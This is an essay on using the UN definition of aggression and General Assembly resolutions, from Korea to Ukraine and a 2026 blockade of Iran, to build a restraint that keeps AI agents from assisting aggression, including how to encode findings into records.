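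Russia's remaining justifications were genocide, "denazification" and self-determination. An agent could disregard the first two as legal grounds, since Russia told the International Court of Justice that it relied on Article 51. On self-determination, Corten and Koutroulis found no precedent in which states as a whole had accepted outside military intervention on that basis. Every element that needed judgment supported the same conclusion as the observable facts.

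The test for Belarus is whether it let Russia use its territory for the aggression. Redaelli and Bultrini (2026), in *Gulf States and Iran*, read Article 3(f) as requiring actual use of the territory for attacks, so a foreign base or a defence agreement is not enough on its own. Russian forces had gathered in Belarus for weeks, crossed from there towards Kyiv, and used its airspace and infrastructure for missile strikes. Redaelli and Bultrini think this clearly fell under Article 3(f).

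Consent is the harder element. Belarus's ruler, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that his country was not an aggressor, according to Charter97's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry Reveals Lukashenka's Aggressive Plans*. *Accomplice or Victim?*, published in *per Concordiam*, concludes that Article 3(f) clearly implicates Belarus because it openly offered Russia its territory for the invasion. Article 3(f) also applies only if Russia's act was aggression, so a mistake about Russia would carry over to Belarus. The definition would have allowed states to judge Belarus more harshly than they did. The UN General Assembly's *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022), which cites the 1974 definition in its preamble, deplored Russia's "aggression" but only Belarus's "involvement" in an unlawful use of force.

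Article 3(f) matters to any government that hosts foreign bases. In 2026 Britain at first refused to let US forces use its bases against Iran. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* says the Attorney General had probably warned that agreeing could itself be aggression under the 1974 definition. On 1 March Britain gave permission for a "specific and limited defensive purpose". An AI agent scheduling flights at such a base would need to know the purpose of each one, and it could rely only on what the government told it.

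### A blockade during an existing war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed, talks in Islamabad collapsed, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. On its face, the blockade fits Article 3(c). The official notice to mariners covered the whole Iranian coastline, and by 11 June US forces had redirected 135 ships and disabled nine, according to Just Security's *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (2026). The US government accepts that a blockade is a use of force under the Charter. Iran's ambassador called it "a clear act of aggression" in the Assembly, as reported in The Express Tribune's *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto* (2026).

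Even the observable facts had to be checked carefully. President Trump announced a blockade of the entire Strait of Hormuz in a post, but within a day US Central Command narrowed it to ships using Iranian ports. Rogiers (2026), in *A Blockade by the Book*, argues that the operation's legality depended on this change, because closing the strait would have cut off the ports of six neutral states. An agent that relied on the president's post would have assessed an operation that the navy never carried out.

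The first-use presumption is much harder to apply. If the blockade was a separate act, the United States used force first, during a ceasefire. If it was part of the war that began on 28 February, the agent has to ask who started that war. In the legal case reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, the United States argues that its forces acted in collective self-defence of Israel in a conflict already under way, and cites letters to the Security Council going back to 2021. Which use of force came first depends on the starting date, and Article 2 has no rule for choosing that date.

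The agent would also find two bodies of law that seem to lead to opposite conclusions. Rogiers concludes that the blockade met the conditions in the law of naval warfare because the United States had declared it, enforced it effectively and impartially, allowed humanitarian supplies, and left neutral ports open. He expressly does not address whether the war itself was lawful. The Just Security analysis holds that the war breached the Charter and that the blockade was therefore unlawful, however well the navy conducted it. These positions are compatible, but a naval planning system that relied on the manuals might check only the conditions Rogiers lists. A restraint on aggression would have to put the Charter first, as the German navy's handbook does when the Charter conflicts with the law of neutrality.

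Enforcement also involved other countries. On 29 May a US aircraft fired a missile into the engine room of the *Lian Star*, a merchant ship flying the Gambian flag, after more than twenty warnings. Article 3(d) covers attacks on "marine and air fleets", and some scholars argue that a single merchant ship is not a fleet. But when an Iranian missile hit one American-flagged tanker in 1987, the United States claimed a right of self-defence. The definition does not settle whether an agent should hold the United States to that earlier argument or adopt the narrower reading.

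Iran may have been an aggressor too. The Gulf states hosting US bases deny that they allowed attacks on Iran from those bases, and Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line between lawful self-defence and unlawful war on Iran* (2026) concludes that Iran committed aggression by attacking those states. An agent would therefore have to classify each attack by who attacked whom, because naming a single aggressor for the whole war would get some of them wrong. How it should classify the blockade depends mostly on whether the February attack was lawful. Just Security reports that this attack is widely regarded as a serious breach of the Charter, but an agent that had only the American account of the threat might well conclude that the attack was lawful.

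### Applying the definition or waiting for a vote

The Assembly wrote the definition for the Security Council, and Resolution 3314 recommends that the Council use it "as guidance". Wilmshurst found that the Council had rarely if ever done so. In 1994 the International Law Commission described the text as a guide for the Council rather than "a definition for judicial use", although it thought a court could get some guidance from it. An agent that applied the definition directly would be acting as a judge, although the text leaves the final decision to governments.

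There is still a good case for letting the agent apply the definition itself. It could act at once. In Ukraine, it would have refused to help Russia six days before the Assembly voted. It could also cover wars that nobody brings to a vote. The Assembly's debate on the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, for example, ended without a resolution. The definition's use is also not confined to the Security Council, since the International Court of Justice has applied part of it, though lawyers dispute whether the whole text reflects customary law.

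The main difficulty is still that the agent's evidence comes largely from its own government. Governments at war already apply the definition in their own favour. *Neighborhood Converted to Complicity in Violation of Jus Cogens*, by Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, works through Article 3 and finds aggression by the United States, Israel and the states that hosted their forces. An agent given its evidence by the opposing side could work through the same article and clear all of those states. A literal reading of the definition may also label too many wars as aggression. The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks many wars since 1945 probably fit the legal definitions, but only some of them deserve to be called aggressive (Walzer, in *The Crime of Aggressive War*).

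An agent that waits for a General Assembly vote leaves judgments about gravity, consent and imminence to states. Those states may be partisan, but their judgments do not depend on what the agent's government tells it. Articles 2 and 4 of the definition, however, give this discretion to the Security Council. Ferencz reports that only China questioned giving it to the Council rather than the Assembly. He compared the permanent members' veto to asking a fox to guard a chicken coop. A designer who chooses the Assembly over the Council has much the same concern about the veto.

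Some critics think the definition is too loose for anyone to apply. In 1974 the Soviet delegate said that it had deprived aggressors of "juridical loopholes and pretexts", and Senegal's delegate predicted that no loopholes would remain. Stone, a severe critic of the text, opens *Hopes and Loopholes in the 1974 Definition of Aggression* (1977) with both claims. Ferencz welcomed the definition as a political step but thought that as a legal instrument it might be "little better than a sieve". A government can say that its force did not breach the Charter, that its acts were too minor to count, that its involvement with a militia was not substantial, or that it was helping a people to free itself.

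A government can use the definition's open clauses to argue its case and still fail to persuade other states, however. Russia relied on self-defence and self-determination in 2022, and Corten and Koutroulis found that other states overwhelmingly rejected its case. The open clauses do most damage when the government making the argument also controls what the judge sees, as it would with an AI it had deployed. This is a better reason to keep the final judgment away from the agent than to discard the definition. An agent can still use Article 3 to identify which operations to question, even if it waits for the Assembly before treating a state as an aggressor. It could probably have recognised the invasion of Ukraine as aggression without a vote, but to judge the blockade of Iran it would have needed to know who began the war, and its own government would have supplied the answer.

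## What Assembly resolutions have said about particular wars

An agent that lets the Assembly judge whether a war is aggression has to act on the wording of its resolutions, which varies widely from war to war. The Assembly has called a few wars aggression. More often it has deplored an "armed intervention", sometimes without naming the state that intervened, or has asked both sides to stop fighting.

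A resolution opens with a preamble, in which the Assembly recalls earlier texts and expresses its concerns. Numbered operative paragraphs follow, in which it finds, condemns, demands or decides. The word "aggression" matters more in an operative paragraph, because the Assembly wants states to act on those paragraphs.

### The March 2022 resolution on Ukraine

In the preamble to Resolution ES-11/1, "Aggression against Ukraine", the UN General Assembly recalled the 1974 definition of aggression but restated only the general wording of Article 1. The resolution doesn't mention the list of acts in Article 3 or the first-use presumption in Article 2, so readers have to work out for themselves which Russian act matched which item. In the preamble, the Assembly also condemned Russia's declaration of a "special military operation" and endorsed the Secretary-General's statement that the offensive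 was against the Charter.

In operative paragraph 2, the Assembly "deplores in the strongest terms the aggression by the Russian Federation against Ukraine" and describes it as a violation of Article 2(4). This wording treats the aggression as a fact without formally announcing a finding. Russia's lawyers could argue that the Assembly therefore made no finding, but the argument is weak because the Assembly could not deplore an aggression unless it thought one had happened. Paragraph 10 also calls the same events "this unlawful use of force".

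In UN usage, "deplores" is milder than "condemns". The Assembly used "condemns" for Russia's decision to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces and "deplores" for the invasion. A system that ranked passages by their verbs would rate the Assembly's objection to the nuclear alert as stronger than its objection to the invasion. But the verb mostly conveys tone, and the legal claim is in the noun "aggression" and the reference to Article 2(4).

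The Assembly then demanded that Russia stop using force and withdraw all its troops "immediately, completely and unconditionally" from all territory within Ukraine's internationally recognised borders. That territory includes Crimea, which Russia had held since 2014, so the demand covered more than the territory Russia had just invaded. The Assembly also demanded that Russia reverse its recognition of Donetsk and Luhansk.

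The Assembly asked much less of Belarus than of Russia. Paragraph 10 deplores Belarus's "involvement" and calls on it to abide by its international obligations, but does not demand that it close its territory to Russian forces. The paragraph also does not settle whether Belarus itself used force unlawfully. An AI agent working for Belarus would therefore get a less certain answer from this text than one working for Russia.

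In several other paragraphs, the Assembly blamed nobody. It called on "the parties" to abide by the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire deals of 2014 and 2015 for eastern Ukraine, and demanded that "all parties" let civilians leave and obey the laws of war. Because one of the Assembly's strongest texts contains these even-handed phrases, finding them in a resolution is no evidence that the Assembly was neutral.

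The UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand an end to the Russian offensive in Ukraine. Global Issues' *General Assembly resolution demands end to Russian offensive in Ukraine* (2022) lists the five countries that voted against as Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

Much of the key sentence came from the draft that Russia had vetoed in the Security Council. The main change was that the Assembly "demands" that Russia cease its use of force, whereas in the vetoed draft, which Gaston quotes, the Council "decides" that it must. The judgment stayed the same, but the order was weaker because the Assembly, unlike the Council, usually cannot issue binding decisions.

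### From an explicit finding to a neutral ceasefire call

The most explicit wording dates from the Korean War. In *Resolution 498 (V)* (1951), the UN General Assembly found that the government of the People's Republic of China had "itself engaged in aggression in Korea" by directly aiding those already committing aggression, meaning North Korea, and by fighting the UN forces there. The Assembly cited no article of the Charter, and it had no definition of aggression until 1974. It treated help for an aggressor as part of China's own aggression, which makes its 2022 language on Belarus look lenient. The cases differ, though, because China had also sent its own troops into battle.

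Paragraph 5 of Resolution 498 (V) also comes close to the restraint that this idea would give an AI system. It calls on all states "to refrain from giving any assistance to the aggressors in Korea". An agent that treated this as an instruction would have known whom to refuse and in which war. ES-11/1 has no such paragraph, so a designer who wanted an AI agent to refuse to help Russia would have to add the rule that the agent should not help an aggressor.

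The roll call in the United Nations Yearbook lists China among the 44 states in favour because the Nationalist government in Taiwan then held the Chinese seat. A program that matched country names might therefore record China as having voted to condemn itself. Saudi Arabia said it was not taking part in the vote, but it is counted among the nine abstentions because the Assembly's president ruled that a delegation that did not participate had abstained.

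In February 1982 the Assembly used equally direct language about an act that involved no new fighting. Israel had captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and extended its law to the territory in December 1981. In Resolution ES-9/1, *The situation in the occupied Arab territories*, the Assembly "declares" that this decision "constitutes an act of aggression" under Article 39 of the Charter and Resolution 3314. The preamble quotes the definition's passages on invasion, occupation and annexation, and the one that rules out any justification for aggression. The Assembly gave a much fuller legal basis here than it did for the invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly also called on states to stop supplying Israel with weapons and to end "all dealings" with it.

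Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, objected to the word "aggression". "No shots were fired, no soldiers were brought into place", she told the meeting, according to the UN General Assembly's *Ninth emergency special session* (1982). Her objection has some merit, since the 1974 definition covers annexation "by the use of force" and the fighting had taken place fourteen years earlier. The Assembly responded by treating the occupation and the annexation as continuous. For an AI restraint, this means that "aggression" in an adopted text does not always refer to a war that has just begun. The tally of 86 to 21, with 34 abstentions, understates the agreement on that word. Spain, for example, called Israel's decision an act of aggression but abstained because of other paragraphs.

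After the United States invaded Panama in December 1989, the Assembly adopted Resolution 44/240, which strongly deplored the intervention by US armed forces and called it a "flagrant violation of international law". The resolution did not use the word "aggression", but it still counts as an Assembly determination because it states that a named country used force unlawfully. An AI agent that searched only for "aggression" would have missed it and gone on helping with the invasion.

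The Assembly had used almost the same sentence six years earlier in Resolution 38/7, about the US-led invasion of Grenada. It deplored "the armed intervention in Grenada" as a flagrant violation of international law but did not say who had intervened, though everyone in the hall knew. An agent could easily have found out from the news, but it would have had to apply the Assembly's finding to those states itself.

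The text on Afghanistan is weaker still. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* notes that Resolution ES-6/2 deplored the armed intervention there without naming the Soviet Union, and called for the "immediate, unconditional and total withdrawal of the foreign troops". The Assembly described the intervention as inconsistent with the principle of respect for every state's sovereignty, but did not call it a flagrant violation of law. The UN General Assembly's *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (1980) records 104 votes in favour, 18 against and 18 abstentions, with 12 members not voting.

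In March 2014, after Russia took Crimea, the Assembly adopted Resolution 68/262, which affirms Ukraine's territorial integrity, states that the referendum in Crimea had "no validity", and asks states not to recognise any change in the region's status. Russia appears only in the title of an old treaty that the preamble recalls. The Assembly addressed the legal effect of the events without describing an intervention or saying who, if anyone, had used force.

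| Resolution | State named as responsible | Operative wording | Legal basis cited | Main demand | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 498 (V), China in Korea, 1951 | China | "Finds" that it "engaged in aggression" | None | Cease hostilities and withdraw; other states not to assist | 44–7–9 |
| ES-9/1, Golan Heights, 1982 | Israel | "Declares" its decision "an act of aggression" | Article 39; Resolution 3314 | Rescind the decision and withdraw; other states to cut ties | 86–21–34 |
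| ES-11/1, Ukraine, 2022 | Russia | "Deplores in the strongest terms the aggression" | Article 2(4); Resolution 3314 in the preamble | Stop using force and withdraw completely | 141–5–35 |
| 44/240, Panama, 1989 | United States | "Strongly deplores" a "flagrant violation of international law" | The Charter's ban on force, in the preamble | Stop the intervention and withdraw | 75–20–40 |
| 38/7, Grenada, 1983 | None | "Deeply deplores" a "flagrant violation of international law" | The Charter's ban on force, in the preamble | Stop the intervention; "foreign troops" to withdraw | 108–9–27 |
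| ES-6/2, Afghanistan, 1980 | None | "Strongly deplores" an "armed intervention" | The principle of sovereignty | "Foreign troops" to withdraw | 104–18–18 |
| 68/262, Crimea, 2014 | None | Referendum has "no validity" | The Charter's ban on force, in the preamble | States not to recognise a change of status | 100–11–58 |

The table runs from the strongest wording to the weakest, and the cutoff for an Assembly determination falls between Panama and Grenada. Four of the seven texts name a state and say it acted unlawfully, and three of those four use the word "aggression". The order near the top is debatable. A lawyer might put the Golan text first because it cites the definition of aggression, or the Ukraine text first because it concerned an actual invasion and passed with the largest majority.

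Resolutions that call for a ceasefire and blame nobody rank below all of these. In December 1971 the Assembly voted 104 to 11, with 10 abstentions, to ask both India and Pakistan to stop fighting and withdraw to their own sides of the border. In December 2023 it demanded a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza in Resolution ES-10/22, which named neither Israel nor Hamas. That resolution passed by 153 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. It had more support than the condemnation of Russia's invasion, so a large majority does not mean that the Assembly has judged anyone.

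Grenada and Panama make the best comparison, because the United States was the intervening power in both and the condemnations were almost word for word the same. The Grenada resolution did not name the United States and got 108 votes, while the Panama resolution named it and got 75, fewer than half of the members. Two resolutions are too few to show how much of that difference came from naming the country, because the invasions also differed in other ways.

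Other resolutions, such as Resolution 36/27, also belong near the top of this order. That resolution condemned Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an "act of aggression", and the Assembly adopted it by 109 votes to 2 with 34 abstentions. The Assembly has used the word "aggression" for a single air raid as well as for a war, but not for the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which lasted nine years, so the word's absence from a resolution is weak evidence that an operation was lawful.

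### How the Ukraine texts changed after 2022

The Assembly kept its strong language on Ukraine for the rest of 2022. In October it condemned the "illegal so-called referendums" that Russia had organised in occupied regions (Resolution ES-11/4), by 143 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions, the most support that any of these texts has had. In November, Resolution ES-11/5 recognised that Russia must answer for its violations of international law "in or against Ukraine", including its aggression, and introduced a register of damage and the prospect of reparations. It passed by 94 votes to 14 with 73 abstentions, nearly fifty fewer votes in favour than in October, though the Assembly had not retreated from its earlier judgment.

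Resolution ES-11/6 marked the first anniversary of the invasion, in February 2023. According to the UN General Assembly's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution on Ukraine (A/ES-11/L.7)* (2023), 141 states voted for it, 7 voted against and 32 abstained; Mali and Nicaragua had joined the original five opponents. The number in favour was the same as in March 2022, but the text had changed. Gaston places the phrase "the aggression by the Russian Federation against Ukraine" in the preamble, where the Assembly deplored its human consequences. The Assembly no longer deplored the aggression itself in an operative paragraph, but it repeated its demand for a complete withdrawal. It also called for a cessation of hostilities, without directing that call at Russia alone.

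In July 2024 the Assembly again used the word "aggression" in the operative part, demanding in its nuclear safety resolution (78/316) that Russia cease its aggression. The vote was 99 to 9, with 60 abstentions. The wording of the Ukraine resolutions has therefore not weakened steadily from year to year.

The largest change came on 24 February 2025, when the Assembly considered two rival drafts. Ukraine and European states had submitted the longer one, which became Resolution ES-11/7. The UN General Assembly's *Advancing a comprehensive, just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025) records its adoption by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions. In the preamble, the Assembly noted with concern that Russia's "full-scale invasion" had lasted three years. In the operative part, it recalled "the need for full implementation" of the resolutions adopted "in response to the aggression against Ukraine",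 in particular the demand that Russia withdraw. In its own *Advancing a comprehensive, just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025), UN Watch, a Geneva organisation that monitors and often criticises the UN, calls this criticism of Russia weak but still classes the text as condemnatory.

The softening is mostly grammatical. In 2022 the Assembly deplored "the aggression by the Russian Federation". By 2025 it was using "the aggression against Ukraine", without the aggressor's name, to identify some older resolutions. A careful reader would still know who was meant, since the same sentence names Russia as the state that must withdraw, but a program that looks for a state's name directly beside the word "aggression" might miss the connection.

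This softer text received 93 votes in 2025, down from 141 for ES-11/1 three years earlier. Eighteen states voted against it, including Russia and the United States. Seven of the eighteen had co-sponsored the draft of ES-11/1: Haiti, Hungary, Israel, the Marshall Islands, Niger, Palau and the United States. The fall in votes does not measure how many states had changed their minds about the invasion, because governments in 2025 were voting on a different text during new peace talks, not on whether the invasion was aggression.

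The United States had submitted the other draft, "The path to peace", in which the Assembly would mourn the dead of a conflict between Russia and Ukraine and ask for a swift end to it. UN Watch's *The path to peace* (2025) describes the original language as neutral. The Assembly amended the draft to replace the reference to a conflict with "the full-scale invasion of Ukraine by the Russian Federation" and to add support for Ukraine's territorial integrity and a just peace. It adopted the amended text as Resolution ES-11/8, with 93 votes in favour, 8 against and 73 abstentions. Russia voted against it, and the United States abstained.

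The Security Council voted on the American text the same day. Russia vetoed two amendments, on territorial integrity and on a just peace, and a third, which referred to the "full-scale invasion", won too few votes to pass. The Council then adopted the neutral, unamended text as Resolution 2774 by 10 votes to none, with 5 abstentions, according to a press release by the United Nations (2025). A system that confused the two documents, which began with nearly the same words, would get the opposite answer about whether the UN had blamed Russia.

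ES-11/8, adopted in 2025, blames Russia for an "invasion", but on its own it would not amount to an Assembly determination of aggression. Calling an invasion "aggression" adds the judgment that the invader had no right to carry it out. The Charter allows some invasions, such as an advance into an aggressor's territory in self-defence. Nobody could seriously read ES-11/8 as leaving open the possibility that Russia's invasion was lawful, but only because the Assembly had already called it aggression in 2022.

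In December 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution ES-11/9, which demanded that Russia return Ukrainian children it had forcibly transferred or deported. The resolution relied on humanitarian law and children's rights. A state can breach those rules in a lawful war as well as an unlawful one, so breaching them is not evidence of aggression.

The most recent resolution on the war itself, ES-11/10, dates from 24 February 2026. According to *EU Statement*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), it has three operative paragraphs, which call for a ceasefire, a just and lasting peace, and confidence-building measures such as prisoner exchanges. None of them deplores the invasion or demands that Russia withdraw. The ceasefire is to be "between the Russian Federation and Ukraine", so the Assembly addressed both countries, including the one it had found to be the victim. The text still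 refers to Russia's full-scale invasion and expresses "grave concern" at continued Russian attacks on civilians and energy infrastructure, as quoted in Ukrinform's *UNGA adopts resolution 'Support for lasting peace in Ukraine'*.

Before the main vote, the United States proposed softening the Ukraine resolution further by removing its language on territorial integrity and a just peace. The Assembly rejected the proposal by 69 votes to 11, with 62 abstentions (Euromaidan Press, *UNGA backs Ukraine’s peace resolution with 107 votes*, 2026), and then adopted the whole text.

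The United Nations press release on this vote opens by saying that the Assembly adopted a resolution "demanding" a ceasefire, but the resolution's verb is "calls for". UN drafters choose between these verbs deliberately, even though the difference is small in ordinary speech. An agent that relied on press summaries would sometimes rate a text as stronger than its wording justifies.

| Resolution | How it refers to the invasion | What it says about withdrawal | For–against–abstaining |
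|---|---|---|---|
| ES-11/1, March 2022 | Deplores Russia's "aggression" | Demands it | 141–5–35 |
| ES-11/6, February 2023 | Russia's "aggression", in the preamble | Repeats the demand | 141–7–32 |
| ES-11/7, February 2025 | "Full-scale invasion"; "the aggression against Ukraine" | Recalls the demand | 93–18–65 |
| ES-11/8, February 2025 | "Full-scale invasion" | Nothing | 93–8–73 |
| ES-11/10, February 2026 | "Full-scale invasion" | No demand in the operative paragraphs | 107–12–51 |

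### Whether the 2022 finding still stands

If a restraint depended only on the Assembly's latest resolution on a war, the agent would have had to refuse Russia's requests in March 2022. In February 2026 the latest resolution called on both sides to cease fire, so the agent might no longer have had to refuse, although Russian troops were still in Ukraine and Russia had met none of the 2022 demands.

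The finding is better read as standing until the Assembly withdraws it. It concerned an event, the invasion that began on 24 February 2022, and nothing that happened later could make that event lawful. The Assembly can revoke a determination openly, as it did in 1991 with Resolution 46/86, a single sentence revoking its 1975 determination that Zionism was a form of racism. That resolution passed by 111 votes to 25, with 13 abstentions. The Assembly has adopted no such resolution on Ukraine. ES-11/7 suggests that it still accepts the finding, since it would hardly ask states to implement fully a set of resolutions that it no longer accepted.

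When a resolution recalls an earlier text, it leaves the content of that text unchanged. *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security*, a later General Assembly resolution on the Soviet war, recalls ES-6/2 and expresses concern at the "continuing foreign armed intervention". Recalling the 1980 text could not supply the name that text had left out. Likewise, the draft of ES-11/7 recalls the 2014 resolution on Crimea alongside the texts of the emergency session, but this does not turn the 2014 resolution into a finding that Russia used force there. An agent that traces such a reference has to rely on what the earlier resolution says.

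Support for the Ukraine resolutions has thinned, which is a reasonable argument against letting old findings stand indefinitely. A government restrained by such a finding could say that its AI was enforcing an opinion the Assembly no longer held. However, every later resolution passed with at least twice as many votes in favour as against, and none of those votes was on whether to withdraw the finding. Still, a diplomat who votes for a ceasefire in 2026 may well want the blame set aside for a while so that talks can succeed. An AI that kept applying the 2022 wording would go against that wish, though the Assembly has never put it into a resolution.

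An Assembly finding of aggression can also remain after the war it concerned has ended. An armistice stopped the fighting in Korea in 1953. In October 1971, Resolution 2758 gave China's seat to the People's Republic, the same government that the Assembly had found guilty of aggression twenty years before, and did not mention that finding. A restraint that treated the 1951 text as a judgment on China in general would have given an AI system no obvious reason ever to stop refusing, while one limited to China's war in Korea would have left almost nothing to refuse after the armistice. Ukraine could pose a harder version of this problem. If Russia and Ukraine agreed a ceasefire and fighting resumed a year later, someone would have to decide whether the 2022 finding covered the new fighting or the Assembly had to vote again.

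## Turning a resolution into a finding an AI system can use

An AI agent that reread the Assembly's resolutions before every task might read them differently each time. It would be safer to read each resolution once and have the agent look up a short record of it, with fields for the state, its conduct and the Assembly's legal description of that conduct. The hard parts are making the record accurately and getting it to the agent unaltered.

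### Obtaining the text and the vote

The Assembly adopted Resolution ES-11/1 on 2 March 2022, but its library record gives 18 March as the publication date. In the sixteen days between, a system could have worked from the draft and the result of the vote. That would have been safe, because the draft already contained the sentence deploring Russia's aggression. But an entry based on the American draft of February 2025 would have missed the reference to Russia's invasion that the Assembly added before adopting it. An entry based on a draft should therefore stay provisional until someone has compared it with the official text.

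The UN library's machine-readable formats cover only catalogue data, such as the title, date and vote. The resolution itself is a PDF. The UN General Assembly record for ES-11/1 links to files in the six official UN languages and in German.

The library also publishes votes by country. The record for the UN General Assembly's *Illegal Israeli actions in occupied East Jerusalem* (2002) shows 114 votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions, with 60 of the 189 members not voting. A letter before each country's name gives its vote, and countries that did not vote have no letter. A program can check that the four numbers add up to the total membership and that there were at least twice as many votes in favour as against. For ES-11/1, the published totals imply that 12 of the 193 members did not vote.

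Unofficial copies are a poor substitute for the official file. Ukrinform, a Ukrainian news agency, published a copy of the UN General Assembly text in which the second paragraph deplores "the Russian Federation's aggression against Ukraine". The official text has "the aggression by the Russian Federation against Ukraine". The meaning is the same, but a program searching for the official wording would not find it in Ukrinform's copy, and a less friendly outlet could have changed the meaning. The record should therefore include a fingerprint of the official file, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file and that changes if even one letter of the file changes.

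### Finding the operative paragraphs

The next step is to separate the operative paragraphs from the preamble. In a 2026 competition, teams had to do this for UN and UNESCO resolutions using only small open models. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system in *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026*. They found that fixed rules were steadier than a language model at this step. Their rules label a paragraph operative if it begins with a number or contains a typical phrase such as "Calls upon", and label everything else preamble. In development, the system sorted about 86% of paragraphs correctly.

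Assembly resolutions are probably easier than the UNESCO texts the competition used to test its entrants, because the Assembly numbers its operative paragraphs. But treating every unrecognised paragraph as preamble is still risky here, because if the rule misses the paragraph containing a finding of aggression, the record will show no finding.

A more basic problem is that the machine-readable text of older resolutions is often bad. *Building an Ensemble LLM Semantic Tagger for UN Security Council Resolutions* (Ghaly, 2026) describes the early documents as scans of typewritten pages, some with English and French in parallel columns that scanning software runs together. Ghaly had seven GPT models clean the text of ten resolutions and then tag names, places and dates. To check for lost or invented words, he compared how often each pair of adjacent characters appeared before and after. The best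 model scored 84.9% when cleaning the scans and 99.99% when only adding tags. The cleaning score is lower partly because the model correctly fixed scanning errors, so it does not show how much of the text the model damaged.

Even at 99.99%, a finding could name the wrong aggressor. If a model turned "aggression by Russia against Ukraine" into "aggression by Ukraine against Russia", the counts of character pairs would hardly change. A person should compare the names in each finding with the original page, which is practical because so few resolutions contain a finding of aggression.

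### A record for ES-11/1

The Assembly treated Russia and Belarus differently in ES-11/1, so the record needs an entry for each.

| Field | Russia | Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A/RES/ES-11/1, official English file and its fingerprint | Same |
| Adoption and vote | 2 March 2022; 141–5–35, with 12 not voting | Same |
| Operative paragraphs | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| Conduct | Use of force against Ukraine | "Involvement" in that use of force |
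| Legal characterisation | "Aggression", in violation of Article 2(4) | Involvement in an "unlawful use of force" |
| Verb | "Deplores in the strongest terms" | "Deplores" |
| Demand | Stop using force; withdraw all troops | Abide by its international obligations |
| Place | Ukraine within its recognised borders | Same |
| Start date | 24 February 2022, from the preamble | None given |
| End date | None given | None given |
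| Scope | The whole campaign | Its part in that campaign |
| Grade | A | B |
| Later texts | Several confirm; none revokes | None revokes |

The grade shows the agent how much the Assembly decided. Grade A is for a full Assembly determination. Grade B is for a named state that the Assembly linked to another state's unlawful force, without stating that the named state used such force itself. Grade C is for texts in which the Assembly deplored an intervention but named nobody as responsible, as with Grenada and Afghanistan. Grade D is for texts with no finding, such as a call for both sides to cease fire.

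Belarus receives a B because the Assembly chose a different word for its conduct. It could arguably receive an A, since a state can hardly be involved lawfully in an unlawful use of force, but raising the grade would replace the Assembly's judgment with the coder's. A designer who wants the restraint to cover Belarus can make grade B a trigger as well, and other states can then see that the designer made that choice.

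The start date and the place in Russia's entry need care. The start date comes from the preamble, so a system that kept only the operative paragraphs would lose it. The place comes from the demand for withdrawal, which includes Crimea, although Russia seized Crimea eight years before the start date. If an agent were asked to supply a garrison there, the demand would cover the garrison's location, but the finding of aggression would not cover the original seizure.

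Each later resolution should get its own entry, linked to the first, so that nobody overwrites the 2022 wording. In February 2023, the United Nations reported, the Assembly again demanded that Russia withdraw, so the link from that resolution would be labeled "confirms". The link from the 2026 ceasefire resolution would be labeled "related, no change". The finding's status would change only if the Assembly explicitly revoked the resolution, as it did in 1991 with its earlier resolution on Zionism.

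It is not yet clear that models can draw such links reliably. The competition also included linking paragraphs within the same document. Tran and colleagues' system produced 13,323 of these links and labelled 15 as contradictions, but the team could not measure how many of the links were right because the organisers had not released the correct answers. The Assembly revokes findings so rarely that a person could link each revocation to the original finding by hand.

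### Wording that needs a rule in advance

Some of the fields depend on choices that a model would otherwise make. The verb is the simplest of these fields. The choice between "condemns" and "deplores" is mostly a matter of tone, so the record should store the verb but leave it out of the grade. A short written list of which words count as a finding would be more predictable than letting a model judge their force from all the text it has read. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested a similar idea, which some American judges and scholars have tried, of asking models for the ordinary meaning of legal terms. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of people.

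The scope of a finding is harder to record. The Assembly's 1981 finding against Israel concerned a single air strike on an Iraqi reactor, so it would be wrong to apply it to all later Israeli air operations. In ES-11/1, the Assembly described Russia's whole campaign in Ukraine as aggression and demanded a complete withdrawal. The record should state whether a finding covers one act or a campaign, and quote the words that support that choice.

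When a finding covers a campaign, the agent also has to know whether a new operation belongs to that campaign. A workable test is whether the same state has been using force against the same opponent without a break since the finding. A Russian missile strike on Kyiv in 2026 passes, but a Russian attack on Moldova fails because the Assembly has made no finding about it. A strike on a third country's cargo ship heading for Odesa is less clear, because the force is part of the same campaign but is used against a state that the resolution does not mention. The test also cannot settle whether fighting that resumes after a ceasefire belongs to the campaign. Whoever keeps the record needs to decide both cases, preferably before an agent encounters them.

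If the Assembly named nobody, the actor field should stay empty. A second field could hold the state that the coder believes was responsible, with the evidence for it. For Grenada that would be the United States, which nobody would dispute. But in a war involving militias or unmarked troops, naming the responsible state may be the most contested judgment in the record, and the agent should not mistake it for the Assembly's finding.

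The resolution's six official language versions differ, but rarely on anything important. In the preamble to the Russian text, the UN General Assembly's *Агрессия против Украины*, the Security Council "called for" an emergency session, while in the French version it "convened" one. This difference doesn't matter. The Chinese title, the UN General Assembly's *对乌克兰的侵略*, carries more risk. Its last word, *qinlüe*, is the standard legal term for aggression, but dictionaries also translate it as "invasion", which does not by itself imply that the force was unlawful. A system that translated only the Chinese text into English could therefore lose the finding of aggression. Software can also damage a text before a model processes it. Text extracted from the Arabic PDF can have letters missing, even from the words for "Security Council".

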